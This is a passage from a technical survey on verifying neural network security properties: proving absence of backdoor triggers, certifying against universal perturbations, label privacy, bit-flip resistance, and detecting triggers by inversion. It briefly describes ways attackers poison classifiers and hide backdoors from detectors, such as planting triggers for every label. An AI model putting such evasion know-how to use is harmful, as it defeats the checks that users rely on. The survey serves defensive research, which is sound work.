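The bounds come from DeepPoly, a verification method that bounds each neuron above and below by linear functions of the neurons in the previous layer. Interval propagation, by contrast, uses only fixed numbers. A network with two pixels, p and q, is enough to show both the conflict and the value of linear bounds. Suppose the network outputs the target label when

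m = max(0, p − q) + max(0, q − p) − 0.6

is positive, which happens when the two pixels differ by more than 0.6. The patch covers p. An image with q = 0 gives the constraint p > 0.6, and an image with q = 1 gives p < 0.4. Each image has patch values that work, but no value works on both, and the solver can see this immediately. VPN would find a value such as 0.9 for the first image, see it fail on the second, exclude 0.9 and go on to try 0.91.

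No patch works on an image with q = 0.5, since p can differ from 0.5 by at most 0.5. Interval propagation can't prove this, because it bounds each of the two ReLU terms between 0 and 0.5, which gives an upper bound of 0.4 on m. DeepPoly can, because it bounds the first term above by 0.5p and the second by 0.5 − 0.5p. These bounds add up to 0.5 for every p, so m is at most −0.1. One such image is enough to rule out the position, and the method looks for one before it calls the slower solver.

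In the three-input network from the previous section, a patch over x₃ causes no conflict. Each input requires x₃ to be above a threshold of at most 0.95, so x₃ = 1 satisfies them all.

The bounds over-approximate the network, so the constraints can be compatible even if no trigger exists. When they are, the method runs the solver's proposed patch on the real network. If the patch fails on any of the images, an optimiser searches for one that works on all of them. The check returns UNSAFE if it finds a real trigger, SAFE if it has ruled out every position, and UNKNOWN otherwise. A SAFE result proves only that no patch works on all K images.

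### From K images to a success rate

A backdoor that works 90% of the time will usually fail on a few images in a large sample, so a proof that no patch works on every image doesn't rule it out. Pham and Sun therefore draw many small random sets of images and run the check on each.

Suppose a trigger with success rate θ exists. It works on all of K random images with probability θᴷ, and in that case the check can't return SAFE. The chance of SAFE is therefore at most 1 − θᴷ, which is about 0.41 for θ = 0.9 and K = 5. If repeated checks return SAFE clearly more than 41% of the time, no such trigger exists.

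A sequential probability ratio test makes "clearly" precise by drawing sets until the evidence is strong enough one way or the other. The user sets two error rates, α and β, and a margin δ around the critical value. With all three at 0.01, the test compares a SAFE probability of 0.3995, which a backdoor would allow, with one of 0.4195, which it wouldn't. It tracks the likelihood ratio of the first to the second. Each SAFE result multiplies the ratio by 0.3995/0.4195 ≈ 0.952, and any other result multiplies it by 0.6005/0.5805 ≈ 1.034. The test accepts that there is no backdoor when the ratio falls to β/(1 − α) ≈ 0.0101, which takes 95 rounds if every result is SAFE.

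For a ReLU network with three hidden layers of 10 neurons, target label 0 took exactly 95 rounds, so every check must have returned SAFE. Label 2 took 188 rounds, which implies 133 SAFE results and 55 others. Those 55 don't prove that the network has a backdoor, since one patch may well work on five images but fail on most of the test set. When a check produces a trigger, the method tries it on the whole test set and reports UNSAFE only if the trigger's success rate there reaches θ.

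In a simpler test, the user would draw just six sets and accept only if all six were SAFE. A 90% backdoor would then pass with a probability of at most 0.4095⁶, about 0.5%. The sequential test needs 95 rounds because it has to separate two probabilities only two percentage points apart. However, it can tolerate many inconclusive checks, whereas the six-set test would usually have failed on label 2.

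If K is too small, nearly every set has a patch that fools the network on every input in it. If K is large, a backdoor would rarely work on the whole set, so each SAFE result is weak evidence and the test needs more of them. The table gives the minimum number of rounds for each setting, calculated from the formula above. It also gives the average running times per network that Pham and Sun measured, with one process for each of the ten target labels.

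| θ | K | Highest SAFE rate a backdoor allows | Fewest rounds | ReLU network, 3 layers of 10 | ReLU network, 5 layers of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5 | 41% | 95 | 32 min | 342 min |
| 0.9 | 10 | 65% | 150 | 47 min | 494 min |
| 0.8 | 5 | 67% | 155 | 56 min | 552 min |
| 0.8 | 10 | 89% | 206 | 69 min | 600 min (time limit) |

### What Pham and Sun proved

In the larger of their two main experiments, Pham and Sun left out the sequential test and ran only the basic check on 51 cleanly trained MNIST networks, using the first 100 test images and a 3-by-3 patch. Forty-five of the networks were small, with three to five hidden layers of 10 to 50 neurons. Each network had ten target labels, making 510 tasks, and the check returned SAFE for 455 (89%). The small networks took between 14 seconds and just under six hours, and a network with three layers of 1,024 neurons took almost four hours.

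The 89% figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because SAFE here means only that no patch works on every one of the images, excluding those that the network misclassifies or that already have the target label. If 90 images remain, a backdoor with a 95% success rate would work on all of them only about 1% of the time, so nearly all such backdoors would pass. The experiment does show that the bounds are tight enough to be useful on networks of this size. Two of the three convolutional networks were trained to resist adversarial examples, but all three passed for every label, so the experiment can't show whether that training helps against backdoors.

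The sequential test, which gives the more meaningful guarantee, ran on only six networks, with four settings and ten labels each, for a total of 240 tasks. Results were best at K = 5 and θ = 0.9, where three networks passed for all ten labels and a fourth passed for nine. Lowering θ to 0.8 led to many timeouts, even with limits of two hours for networks with three hidden layers and ten hours for those with five. The network with five layers of 50 Tanh neurons timed out on every task. Tanh is a smooth activation function, and DeepPoly's bounds are probably looser for it.

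The two triggers mentioned in the previous section came from the smaller Tanh network, which is clean and has three layers of 10 neurons. They send at least 80% of the test images to labels 2 and 5. Pham and Sun suggest that the triggers are universal perturbations, and recommend that users investigate such a network further.

They also tested whether the method can find a planted trigger. They poisoned 45 networks with a white square, and in 33 of them the attack reached a success rate of 80%. The optimiser recovered the exact square in all 33, taking about 50 seconds on average. This was easier than the task a user would face, because the search used only images on which the planted square was known to work.

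### Exactly what SAFE covers

After a sequential test with θ = 0.9, SAFE means that no 3-by-3 patch, placed at the same position in every image, makes the network assign the chosen target label to 90% or more of the MNIST test images. The method checks one target label at a time, and its result can be wrong. With β = 0.01, the test misses a backdoor at most about 1% of the time, so over ten labels the chance of at least one false SAFE could approach 10%. The 1% bound applies only to backdoors that work on at least 90.3% of images, because a rate of exactly 90% falls inside the margin δ.

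The guarantee doesn't cover images from another source or a patch that moves from image to image, and it doesn't automatically cover smaller patches. Pham and Sun suggest that a user who doesn't know the trigger's shape can choose a square large enough to contain it, and that a SAFE result will still be sound. This is true only if the extra pixels are the same in every image. The constraints give all nine pixels of a 3-by-3 patch the same values in every image, but a 2-by-2 trigger inside it leaves five pixels unchanged, and these may differ between images. The difference hardly matters in the black corners of MNIST digits, but it would in photographs, where the user would have to run a separate check for each shape or give the extra pixels their own variables in each image.

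Some other kinds of trigger need only small changes to the method. The user can cover a backdoor that affects only images of one class by drawing the K images from that class. If the attacker blends the trigger into the image instead of stamping it on top, the constraints are still linear provided the user knows the blending ratio. Triggers that imitate reflections are harder to handle, because the constraint would have to describe where the reflection falls in each picture.

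### Bounding a shared perturbation

Much of the later work concerns universal perturbations rather than patches. A universal perturbation δ can change every pixel in an image, but none by more than ε. *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2023) presented the first method for certifying a trained network against universal perturbations, and it counts backdoor triggers among them.

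Zeng and colleagues start from linear bounds on each image's margin, of the form a·δ + b. They treat δ as a single unknown shared by all the images and use an optimiser to find the δ that leaves the fewest images provably correct. The optimiser needs yes-or-no variables only for images and labels, not for neurons, so this step doesn't get much harder as the network grows. An ordinary verifier would minimise each image's bound separately, which gives b − ε‖a‖₁, where ‖a‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients. On one MNIST network at ε = 8/255, the shared δ raised the proportion of images certified as correct from 40.7% to 52.0%. On the largest MNIST network, neither method certified any images at that ε.

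Banerjee and Singh improve on this by linking the images earlier, while the verifier is still computing the bounds. When a ReLU neuron is undecided, the line αz is a valid lower bound on its output for any slope α between 0 and 1, where z is the neuron's input. Earlier methods pick the slopes for each image alone. RACoon, Banerjee and Singh's verifier, tunes the slopes of several images together to make the following quantity as large as possible:

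Σᵢ λᵢaᵢ − ε Σⱼ |Σᵢ λᵢLᵢⱼ|

Here aᵢ is the lower bound on image i's margin when δ is zero, Lᵢⱼ is the coefficient of pixel j in that bound, and the weights λᵢ are non-negative and add up to 1. If the result is zero or more, no single perturbation fools all the images. Summing the coefficients before taking the absolute value tightens the bound. When a change to pixel j would lower one image's margin and raise another's, their coefficients have opposite signs and partly cancel. In the previous section's example of two inputs with margins 0.2 + δ and 0.2 − δ, the coefficients are 1 and −1, so with equal weights they cancel completely and leave a bound of 0.2.

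The table shows some of the results. Each figure is a proved lower bound on accuracy when the worst shared perturbation is applied to 20 MNIST or 10 CIFAR-10 images, averaged over ten random draws.

| Network | ε | Each image alone | Shared δ, separate bounds (Zeng and colleagues) | Shared δ, joint bounds (Banerjee and Singh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary training | 0.08 | 38.5% | 48.0% | 54.0% |
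| MNIST, interval-based training | 0.13 | 74.5% | 75.0% | 89.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 1/255 | 52.0% | 55.0% | 58.0% |
| CIFAR-10, interval-based training | 6/255 | 17.0% | 17.0% | 39.0% |

The gain of 22 points in the last row is the largest that Banerjee and Singh report, and on other networks joint bounds added as little as three points. The extra running time is small, since no average exceeded 12 seconds. But the method doesn't scale to networks trained on large datasets such as ImageNet.

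These figures concern small batches, so they need a statistical step as well. Zeng and colleagues have a neat argument for it. Some perturbation is the worst one for the whole population, and which one it is doesn't depend on the images that anyone happens to draw. On a random batch, the share of images that the method certifies against this perturbation will be close to the share in the population. The optimiser's minimum over all perturbations can't be higher than the figure for this particular one. So the batch result, minus an allowance t for sampling error, is a lower bound for the population. For n images and a failure probability ξ, the allowance solves

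(1 + 4t) ln(1 + 4t) − 4t = (4/n) ln(1/ξ).

At 90% confidence, t is about 11.5 percentage points for 100 images and 3.5 for 1,000. With 1,000 images, Zeng and colleagues certified that an MNIST network stays at least 84.7% accurate under any shared perturbation of up to 6/255.

This kind of certificate is broader than Pham and Sun's in that it covers perturbations of the entire image and every wrong label at once. But the limit on ε excludes the standard backdoor. A white square on a black background changes pixels by the full 255 steps, and if δ may change every pixel that much, it can turn any image into any other, so no useful certificate can hold. When Zeng and colleagues planted a faint trigger that changed pixels by at most 5/255, the certified accuracy fell sharply before ε reached 5/255, while a clean network's did not. With a BadNets trigger, the poisoned and clean networks had similar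 curves. They could still identify the target label by adversarially training new models on the poisoned data and comparing certified accuracy class by class, but this method detects backdoors rather than proving their absence, and it requires the training data.

Branch and bound, which makes verifiers for single inputs complete, has also been applied to this problem. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) describes the tool RABBit as an early use of branch and bound against universal perturbations. RABBit splits cases on individual neurons, as ordinary verifiers do. The 2026 method instead splits on the difference between a neuron's values in two runs, which narrows the range of the quantity that matters when comparing runs. That method targets global robustness, so whether its splitting would help rule out triggers is an open question.

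### Training networks that are easier to certify

A network's certified accuracy depends heavily on its training, as the table suggests. Ordinary certified training computes worst-case bounds around each training image and adjusts the weights to improve them. This makes proofs easier but greatly reduces accuracy. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* presents CITRUS, a method that loses less accuracy because it defends only against perturbations that several images share.

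For each image in a small batch, CITRUS first finds a perturbation that makes the network misclassify it. It then trains the network to classify each image correctly within small boxes around the perturbations found for the other images. It leaves out the image's own perturbation because one that works on only a single image is not universal. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, CITRUS reached 63.1% accuracy on unperturbed images, compared with 52.8% for the best earlier certified method. Including each image's own perturbation in training lowered this accuracy to 50.2% and barely changed certified accuracy.

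Certified accuracy against shared perturbations was 39.9%, slightly below the 41.6% of the best earlier method. At 2/255, and on the harder TinyImageNet dataset, CITRUS was ahead on both measures. So the main gain is in ordinary accuracy, which is still far below that of networks trained without regard to proofs. One such network, trained on universal perturbations but without bounds, reached 94.9% accuracy, but the verifier could certify only 1.5%. Its actual robustness may be far higher, but these tools can't prove it.

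The guarantee comes from running a relational verifier on the finished network, here on five images at a time. Training alone can't provide it, because the small boxes don't cover all the allowed perturbations. Certified training of this kind doesn't assume anything about who supplied the data. Guarantees that limit how much an attacker can influence training are separate.

### Can the standard property format express a shared trigger?

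Verifiers need a common format for a problem before they can compete on it or share tools for it. The standard format is VNN-LIB, a language for queries about a network's inputs and outputs. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that VNN-LIB could refer to only one network at a time and needed special tooling to state properties that compare several runs. VPN fits within these limits, unlike Pham and Sun's constraints, because each of its queries concerns a single image, and ordinary code outside the verifier tests the patch on the other images.

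The usual workaround was to merge K copies of the network into one large model file. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the verifier then examines a different file from the one people run, and that it can't reuse the bounds it has computed for one copy on the others. Their new version of the language lets a query declare several networks and mark one as equal to another, which is enough to express a shared trigger at a given position. The query declares K equal copies, one for each image, and fixes the pixels outside the patch to those of that image. It also requires the patch pixels to match across all copies and the target label to win in each. If no assignment satisfies the query, no trigger in that patch works on all K images.

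A VNN-LIB query can allow a trigger to miss a few inputs, but this is awkward to write because the language has "and" and "or" but no way to count. A query always checks whether *some* assignment of values satisfies the conditions, so it can't express whether there is a trigger that works on *every* input in a region. It can't express probabilities either, so a success rate over a population has to come from a statistical test outside the query, as in Pham and Sun's method.

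## Which other security properties can be stated and proved?

Ruling out triggers is hard partly because the specification alternates between "for all" and "there is". Several other security properties need only "for all". Each must hold for every pair of inputs, every record in a training set or every small fault in memory, so a single counterexample refutes it. These properties still go beyond local robustness because each compares several runs, and those about training records and memory faults compare runs of different networks.

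### Stability for every input

Local robustness covers the surroundings of one input. The obvious way to extend it to the whole network is to let that input vary too:

for all x, x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, L(x) = L(x′).

Boetius and Leue (2023) point out in *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* that a network can satisfy this property only by producing the same output everywhere, which would make it useless. Suppose a network labels one photograph "cat" and another "dog", and we gradually blend the first into the second in steps smaller than ε. If no step can change the label, the last picture must get the same label as the first, but it doesn't. So the property fails at every decision boundary, the surface where one label changes to another, however small ε is.

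A property like this is a hyperproperty, meaning it relates several runs of the same network. Because the correct label isn't specified, only the pair x and x′ together can be a counterexample.

Boetius and Leue describe two ways to repair the definition. One limits how much the scores may change between neighbouring inputs but lets the label change where two scores are nearly equal. The other adds an extra label meaning "not robust here" and requires neighbouring inputs to have the same label unless at least one has the extra label. A network that gives every input the extra label meets this requirement, so its usefulness needs a separate check.

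Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, use the network's confidence instead. The softmax function turns scores s₁, …, sₙ into positive numbers that add up to 1, by dividing each exp(sᵢ) by the sum of all the exponentials. The confidence, conf(x), is the largest of these numbers. The repaired property is

for all x, x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε, if conf(x) > κ then L(x) = L(x′).

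Neighbours may now have different labels, but only if the network's confidence is at most κ on both.

For example, suppose a network has one input x between 0 and 1 and two labels, whose scores differ by 10(x − 0.5). The label changes at 0.5, so the naive property fails for every ε. If ε is 0.1, any input that has a neighbour with the other label lies within 0.1 of the boundary, so its scores differ by at most 1 and its confidence is at most 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73. The repaired property therefore holds at κ = 0.74.

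Confidence depends on the scale of the scores, which weakens this property. If the supplier of this network divides both scores by 10, every label stays the same, but the confidence never exceeds 0.63. The property then holds at κ = 0.63 for any ε, because no input has high enough confidence for it to apply. A user should therefore also check how many real inputs have a confidence above κ. Even if most do, the property with a small ε does not cover patch triggers.

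To verify the property, Athavale and colleagues joined two copies of the network (self-composition) and gave the result to Marabou, one of the verifiers that VPN used. Existing verifiers couldn't handle the exponentials in softmax, so the team bounded softmax with linear functions. These bounds keep the method sound but can produce false counterexamples. The team tested the method on four networks trained on public datasets and used binary search to find the lowest κ at which a network passes.

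The false counterexamples were common. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) compares this method with a newer tool, TwoSafe, allowing two hours per task. Whenever TwoSafe proved the property and the older method reported a counterexample, manual inspection showed that the counterexample was false.

Boetius and Leue offer a more general construction for verifiers that accept only a box of inputs and a condition on one output. They place a small hand-built network in front of the two copies. It takes an input x and a shift τ, with each entry of τ between −ε and ε, and passes on x and x + τ, clipped to the valid range. Another small network after the copies computes

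Δ − maxⱼ |yⱼ − y′ⱼ|,

where y and y′ are the two lists of scores and Δ is the largest change allowed. The result is negative exactly when some score moves too far. ReLU neurons can compute all of this without approximation, since max(a, b) = ReLU(a − b) + b and |a| = max(a, −a). This is a systematic version of the merged model files that people used before VNN-LIB 2.0. It lets an ordinary verifier accept the question, but specialised methods may still be necessary to answer it in reasonable time.

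### A field that must not matter

In computer security, non-interference means that a secret input has no effect on what an observer can see. Split the input of a classifier into a secret field s and the remaining fields r. The property is

for all s, s′ and r, L(s, r) = L(s′, r).

In that case, someone who knows r and sees the label learns nothing about s. The same formula expresses a form of fairness if s is a person's sex or age.

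Decision boundaries cause no problem here, because r is identical in both runs. Athavale and colleagues cite the general definition of global fairness, which also lets the other fields differ by up to ε. The problem then recurs, so they add the confidence condition there too. That condition suits secrecy poorly, because it allows the secret to decide any label that the network gives with confidence κ or less, and the observer sees those labels as well.

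Non-interference can rule out a backdoor whose trigger lies entirely in one field. In the three-input network with the possible trigger x₃, the inputs (0.2, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3, 1) differ only in x₃ but get labels 0 and 1, so they refute non-interference for x₃. The specifier only needs to know that x₃ should be irrelevant, and doesn't need a success rate, input distribution or clean reference. An engineer who knows that x₃ is an emergency flag would not ask for the property, because the flag should affect the label. The approach is little help with images, because a patch can cover pixels that matter in one image but not in another.

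The property also covers only the named field and the label. A classifier that ignores sex but uses occupation can still give labels that correlate with sex. If the secret changes the scores but not the label, an observer who sees the scores can still learn something about the secret.

### Removing one person from the training data

Some secrets are in the training data rather than the input. In a membership inference attack, the attacker queries a network to find out whether a particular record was in its training set. If the training set contains only records of patients with a certain disease, a successful attack reveals a diagnosis. The attacker may need only the predicted labels, which are all that some commercial services return.

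Reshef, Kabaha and colleagues (2023), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Local Differential Classification Privacy*, define a property that guards against this. Let N be the network trained on a dataset D, and let N₋ᵣ be the network that the same training procedure produces after someone removes record r. For a set of inputs I and a label y, the property is

for all x in I and all r in D, both N and N₋ᵣ give x the label y.

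If it holds, no label on an input in I reveals whether any one record was in the training data. The set I can be a single input, all inputs within some distance of it, or all inputs that differ from it only in a sensitive field. (Read the other way round, the property limits what a single poisoned record could have done to these labels.)

With |D| records, the property concerns |D| + 1 networks, or 32,562 for Adult Census, a dataset for predicting whether a person earns over $50,000 a year. Removing one record can shift every weight slightly, and no simple formula gives the new values, so the direct approach is to train all the networks. For a network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons, training them all took 45 hours on one GPU, and checking a single set I on every network took almost three more hours.

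However, the networks are nearly alike, so a verifier can analyse them together. A hyper-network has the same layers as the original, but each weight is an interval that contains the values of that weight in all the networks. If the verifier proves that the hyper-network always gives label y, then every network inside it does too.

Like other over-approximations, the intervals also include networks that nobody trained. Suppose two networks, with weights (w₁, w₂) of (1.0, 0.5) and (1.2, 0.7), give label 1 when w₁x₁ − w₂x₂ is positive. At the input (0.5, 0.8), the expression equals 0.10 for the first and 0.04 for the second, so both give label 1. The hyper-network has w₁ in [1.0, 1.2] and w₂ in [0.5, 0.7], so it includes the weights (1.0, 0.7). The proof fails because these weights give −0.06.

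Reshef and colleagues' tool, Sphynx, saves training time by predicting the intervals. It trains about 7% of the networks, fits a probability distribution to the observed values of each weight, and picks an interval that should also contain most of the unobserved values. It then checks a set I in about a second. On three datasets, with networks of up to two layers of 100 neurons or four of 50, Sphynx agreed with the exhaustive method in 93.3% of cases. In 5.5% it failed to confirm a property that was true. In the remaining 1.1% it confirmed a property that was false, because some real network lay outside the predicted intervals. Sphynx therefore gives strong statistical evidence rather than a proof, and false confirmations are the more worrying error for a privacy guarantee.

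### A privacy guarantee for any query

Checking chosen inputs doesn't protect a service that has to answer whatever people send it. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Guarding the Privacy of Label-Only Access to Neural Network Classifiers*, cover every possible input by giving random answers where the label might depend on one person's record. Their guarantee is individual differential privacy. A randomised procedure A has this property for a dataset D and a budget b if

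e⁻ᵇ Pr[A(D′) ∈ O] ≤ Pr[A(D) ∈ O] ≤ eᵇ Pr[A(D′) ∈ O]

for every set of outputs O and every D′ that differs from D by one record. Here D′ is D with one record removed. A small b means that the answers would have had almost the same probabilities without that record, and b = 0 means exactly the same. Ordinary differential privacy requires this for every possible D, while the individual version protects only the people in the dataset at hand.

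The LUCID tool computes a bound βc for each label c. This is the largest margin with which N gives label c to any input that at least one of the networks N₋ᵣ labels differently. LUCID runs N on each query. If the margin of the winning label is above that label's bound, all the networks agree and LUCID returns the label. Otherwise it picks a label at random. With two labels, it picks N's label 50% of the time for b = 0 and 62% for b = 1. LUCID also stores its random answers, so repeating a query doesn't help the attacker.

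Finding βc means searching all possible inputs and thousands of networks. LUCID begins by combining all the networks into one hyper-network, whose weights are intervals. Unlike Sphynx, it computes these intervals from the actual weights of all the networks, so the intervals are certain to contain those weights. An exact solver then gives a first bound on βc. If the intervals are too wide, the bound will be too high, so LUCID groups networks with similar weights and builds a tighter hyper-network for each group.

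Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen illustrate this with four networks. The hyper-network for all four gives a bound of 0.55. After a split, the bound is 0.21 for the first three networks together and 0.52 for the fourth alone. The answer is 0.52, and LUCID doesn't have to analyse the first three separately because none of them can exceed 0.21. After eight hours, a comparable program without hyper-networks had analysed fewer than 5% of the networks it had to check.

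The tests used four datasets, fully connected networks with up to two layers of 100 neurons or four of 30, and small convolutional networks. At b = 0, accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points on average. The drop was 0.2 points on one credit-default network and 5.1 on a network that detects hidden cryptocurrency mining. The bounds took 4.8 hours to compute on average, and LUCID then answered each query in less than a millisecond. Running every query through all the networks randomises no more answers than necessary, so it lowered accuracy by only 0.12 points, but it took 25 seconds per answer.

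Two established methods that add noise during training lost far more accuracy than LUCID under a strict budget. At b = 0.02, the lowest budget they could reach, accuracy fell by 42 points with one method and 29 with the other. At b = 1, the better of them lost 2.7 points, compared with 1.1 for LUCID. The comparison somewhat favors LUCID, because the older methods protect any dataset, and one of them remains private even if someone publishes the weights.

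LUCID's guarantee covers one record at a time, so it is weaker for a person with several records in the data. If b is above zero, the privacy loss also adds up over many queries. Both LUCID and Sphynx assume that training makes the same random choices with and without the record, since otherwise there would be no single N₋ᵣ for comparison.

A subtler limitation is that LUCID computes its bounds from the private data, but its guarantee holds only with those bounds fixed. If removing a record also changed a bound, different queries would get random answers, and the definition does not cover what an attacker might learn from that.

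### Flipped bits in memory

Verification usually assumes that the network in use has the same weights the verifier examined. An attacker may be able to change the weights afterwards without access to the file that stores them. In a Rowhammer attack, a program repeatedly reads certain rows of a memory chip until electrical interference flips bits in neighboring rows, which changes the network if those neighboring rows hold its weights.

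Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, present the first method for proving that such an attack can't succeed. A quantised network stores each weight as a small integer, which it multiplies by a fixed scale when it runs. In the usual 8-bit format, flipping the top bit turns 85 into −43. For a set of inputs I with the correct label g, the property is

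for all changes ρ of up to n bits in one weight or bias, and all x in I, Lρ(x) = g,

where Lρ(x) is the label after the change. The general definition allows changes to several parameters, but the tool, BFAVerifier, handles only one. Zhang and colleagues justify this by noting that attackers can't fully control which bits flip, that the most common tools usually manage only one, and that a single well-chosen bit is often enough.

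An 8-bit parameter can change in 162 ways if up to four of its bits may flip. The largest network that BFAVerifier checked in full has five hidden layers of 100 neurons and about 129,900 parameters, so altering just one parameter can produce about 21 million different networks.

BFAVerifier therefore treats the attacked parameter as an interval, as the privacy tools do. For example, flipping one bit of a 4-bit weight of −1, stored as 1111, gives 7, −5, −3 or −2. BFAVerifier analyses the negative and positive values separately, using an extension of DeepPoly, because a single interval from −5 to 7 would let the weight push the next neuron in either direction, which would loosen the bounds. If the proof fails, it keeps halving the interval. It passes any parameters still in doubt to an exact solver, which makes the method complete for ReLU networks. In one set of 8-bit tests, the interval analysis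 took 15 GPU-hours, compared with 488 for analysing every altered network separately.

Verification often shows that a network is vulnerable. BFAVerifier proved or refuted the property in all 2,160 tasks on small MNIST networks with 8,000 to 52,000 parameters. Zhang and colleagues report that for the mildest attack on the 8-bit versions, in which one bit flips and the image doesn't change, the tool proved the property in 51 of 120 tasks and refuted it in 69. In each of those networks, the interval analysis had already shown over 99% of the parameters to be safe on average. An attacker needs only one of the remaining parameters, but an engineer can use the analysis to identify the few that should be stored in protected memory.

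The results for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system, are worse. Zhang and colleagues took 55 pairs of a network and a safety property they had already proved for it, and checked whether the property would still hold after flips of up to one, two or four bits in any one parameter. Of the 165 resulting tasks, BFAVerifier proved 14, refuted 133 and ran out of time on 18. In most of these tasks, then, a memory fault in a single parameter can violate a safety property that was proved for the original network.

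BFAVerifier did better on the network with 129,900 parameters, where it proved 296 of 360 tasks, refuted 10 and didn't finish the other 54 within an hour. Zhang and colleagues also ran the interval analysis on networks with up to 6 million parameters, but only for a random sample of the parameters in each layer, so those results don't certify a whole network.

The property leaves out simultaneous changes to several parameters. The network with 129,900 parameters has over 8 billion possible pairs. The property also leaves out faults in the values the network computes while running, and the tests don't cover networks that store their weights as floating-point numbers. In that format, one flipped bit can turn 0.078125 into 1.25 × 2¹²⁴. Zhang and colleagues think an attacker can almost always succeed against these networks, so they recommend looking for attacks instead of proofs.

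The paper also lists the absence of backdoors among the properties its definition can express. But as written, the definition constrains one run of the network at a time, so it would still need linked copies of the network to express a trigger shared by many images.

### How much the specifier has to supply

The table ranks these properties from least to most by how much someone has to decide or provide before verification can start. All of them also need a range of valid inputs.

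| Property | What the specifier supplies | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-interference | The field that must not matter | Two inputs that differ only in that field |
| Local robustness | An input and a distance | One nearby input with another label |
| Global robustness with confidence | A distance and a confidence threshold | Two nearby inputs with different labels, one of them confident |
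| Resistance to bit flips | A set of inputs, their correct label, the number format, and limits on parameters and bits | One altered network and one input |
| Privacy of labels | The training data, the training procedure and its random choices, and a set of inputs or a privacy budget | One record and one input, after retraining without the record |
| Absence of backdoors | A class of triggers, the forbidden behaviour, a success threshold, an input distribution and a clean reference | One trigger, plus an estimate of its success rate |

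The ranking is rough, because some items are much easier to supply than others. A company that trained its own network has everything on the privacy list, but someone who downloaded it has almost none. The items for backdoors are mostly matters of judgement, and better records wouldn't settle them.

Some security goals don't appear in the table because they have no agreed formal statement. One is resistance to model extraction, in which an attacker uses a network's answers to build a copy of it. Reshef and colleagues list extraction among the known privacy attacks, but their property doesn't address it. Because every correct answer reveals something about the network, a definition would have to specify how many queries the attacker may make, what the attacker already knows, and how closely a copy must match the original to count as stolen. Some networks can't be protected at all. If a model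 computes a weighted sum of m inputs plus a constant and returns the exact result, m + 1 well-chosen queries reveal every weight.

Property inference is another gap. The attacker wants to learn a fact about the training data as a whole, such as the proportion of patients with a certain disease. Removing one record hardly changes that proportion, so a network can satisfy the privacy properties above and still reveal it. A definition would have to separate the facts about the data that the network should learn from those it should not reveal, but a statistic that is legitimate to learn in one application may be a trade secret in another.

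## What can testing and inspection establish about a finished model?

Most networks are far too large for anyone to prove that they have no backdoor trigger. An alternative is to run the network on many inputs and count its mistakes.

Suppose the network fails on a fraction p of the inputs it will receive, and a tester draws n of these inputs at random. All n tests pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is about −3. If all n tests pass, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, or about three in a million after a million tests.

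That guarantee is useful against accidents, but a trigger rarer than three in a million could still exist, and real triggers can be much rarer. If the test images are random pixels, a particular 3-by-3 grey pattern appears at a particular place in one image in 256⁹, so a tester would need about 10²² images to have a good chance of seeing it. The bound also offers little protection against an attacker, who doesn't draw inputs at random.

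Sampling works much better once the tester suspects a particular trigger. If the tester stamps that trigger on 29 random images and none of them gets the target label, the trigger's success rate is below 10% with 95% confidence, since 0.9²⁹ is about 0.047. Finding the trigger is the hard part. Most detectors for finished models either search for a trigger (trigger inversion) or look for statistical marks that a backdoor has left in the parameters (weight analysis).

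### Searching for a trigger

Trigger inversion became a standard method with Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019. For each label t, Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest patch that sends all the available clean images to t. A mask m has one entry between 0 and 1 for each pixel, and a pattern v holds the new pixel values. The stamped image is (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ v, where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. A pixel with mask value 1 takes its value from the pattern, and a pixel with mask value 0 stays as it was. The search minimises

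Σₓ ℓ(N((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ v), t) + λ‖m‖₁

over m and v. The loss ℓ is small when the network confidently gives the stamped image the label t. The term ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's entries, which measures the size of the patch, and λ sets how heavily size counts against success. The method is gradient descent, as in training, except that the weights stay fixed while the mask and pattern change.

In a clean network, turning every digit into a 7 should take a large patch. A backdoor provides a shortcut to its target label, so the patch for that label should be much smaller than the others. Suppose the ten searches on a digit classifier end with patches of 9, 62, 70, 75, 78, 80, 84, 85, 90 and 96 pixels. The median is 79, and the median distance from it is 7.5. Neural Cleanse multiplies that distance by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation, and gets 11.1. The 9-pixel patch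 is 70 pixels below the median, so it scores 70/11.1 ≈ 6.3. The next smallest patch scores only 1.5. Neural Cleanse flags patches below the median that score above 2, so it would report a backdoor targeting the label with the 9-pixel patch.

If a search finds a small patch that works, anyone can stamp it on fresh images and measure how often it succeeds. That is solid evidence of a weakness, but not of an attacker, since natural trojans give the same result. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence, because gradient descent may settle on a large patch when a small one exists, or stop too soon. Reese and colleagues describe a trojaned TrojAI model on which the patch for the target label was still larger than the patches for many other labels until the fifth round of optimisation. K-Arm, a scanner that one of the TrojAI teams developed, eventually exposed this backdoor because it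 also considers how fast each patch is shrinking. Working on one promising label at a time cut its scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with older scanners that search for every label.

Another TrojAI team showed that an attacker can also deliberately hide a backdoor from gradient-based searches, without weakening it, by shaping how the network responds to inputs near the trigger. A cruder method is to plant a backdoor for every label, so that no label's patch size stands out.

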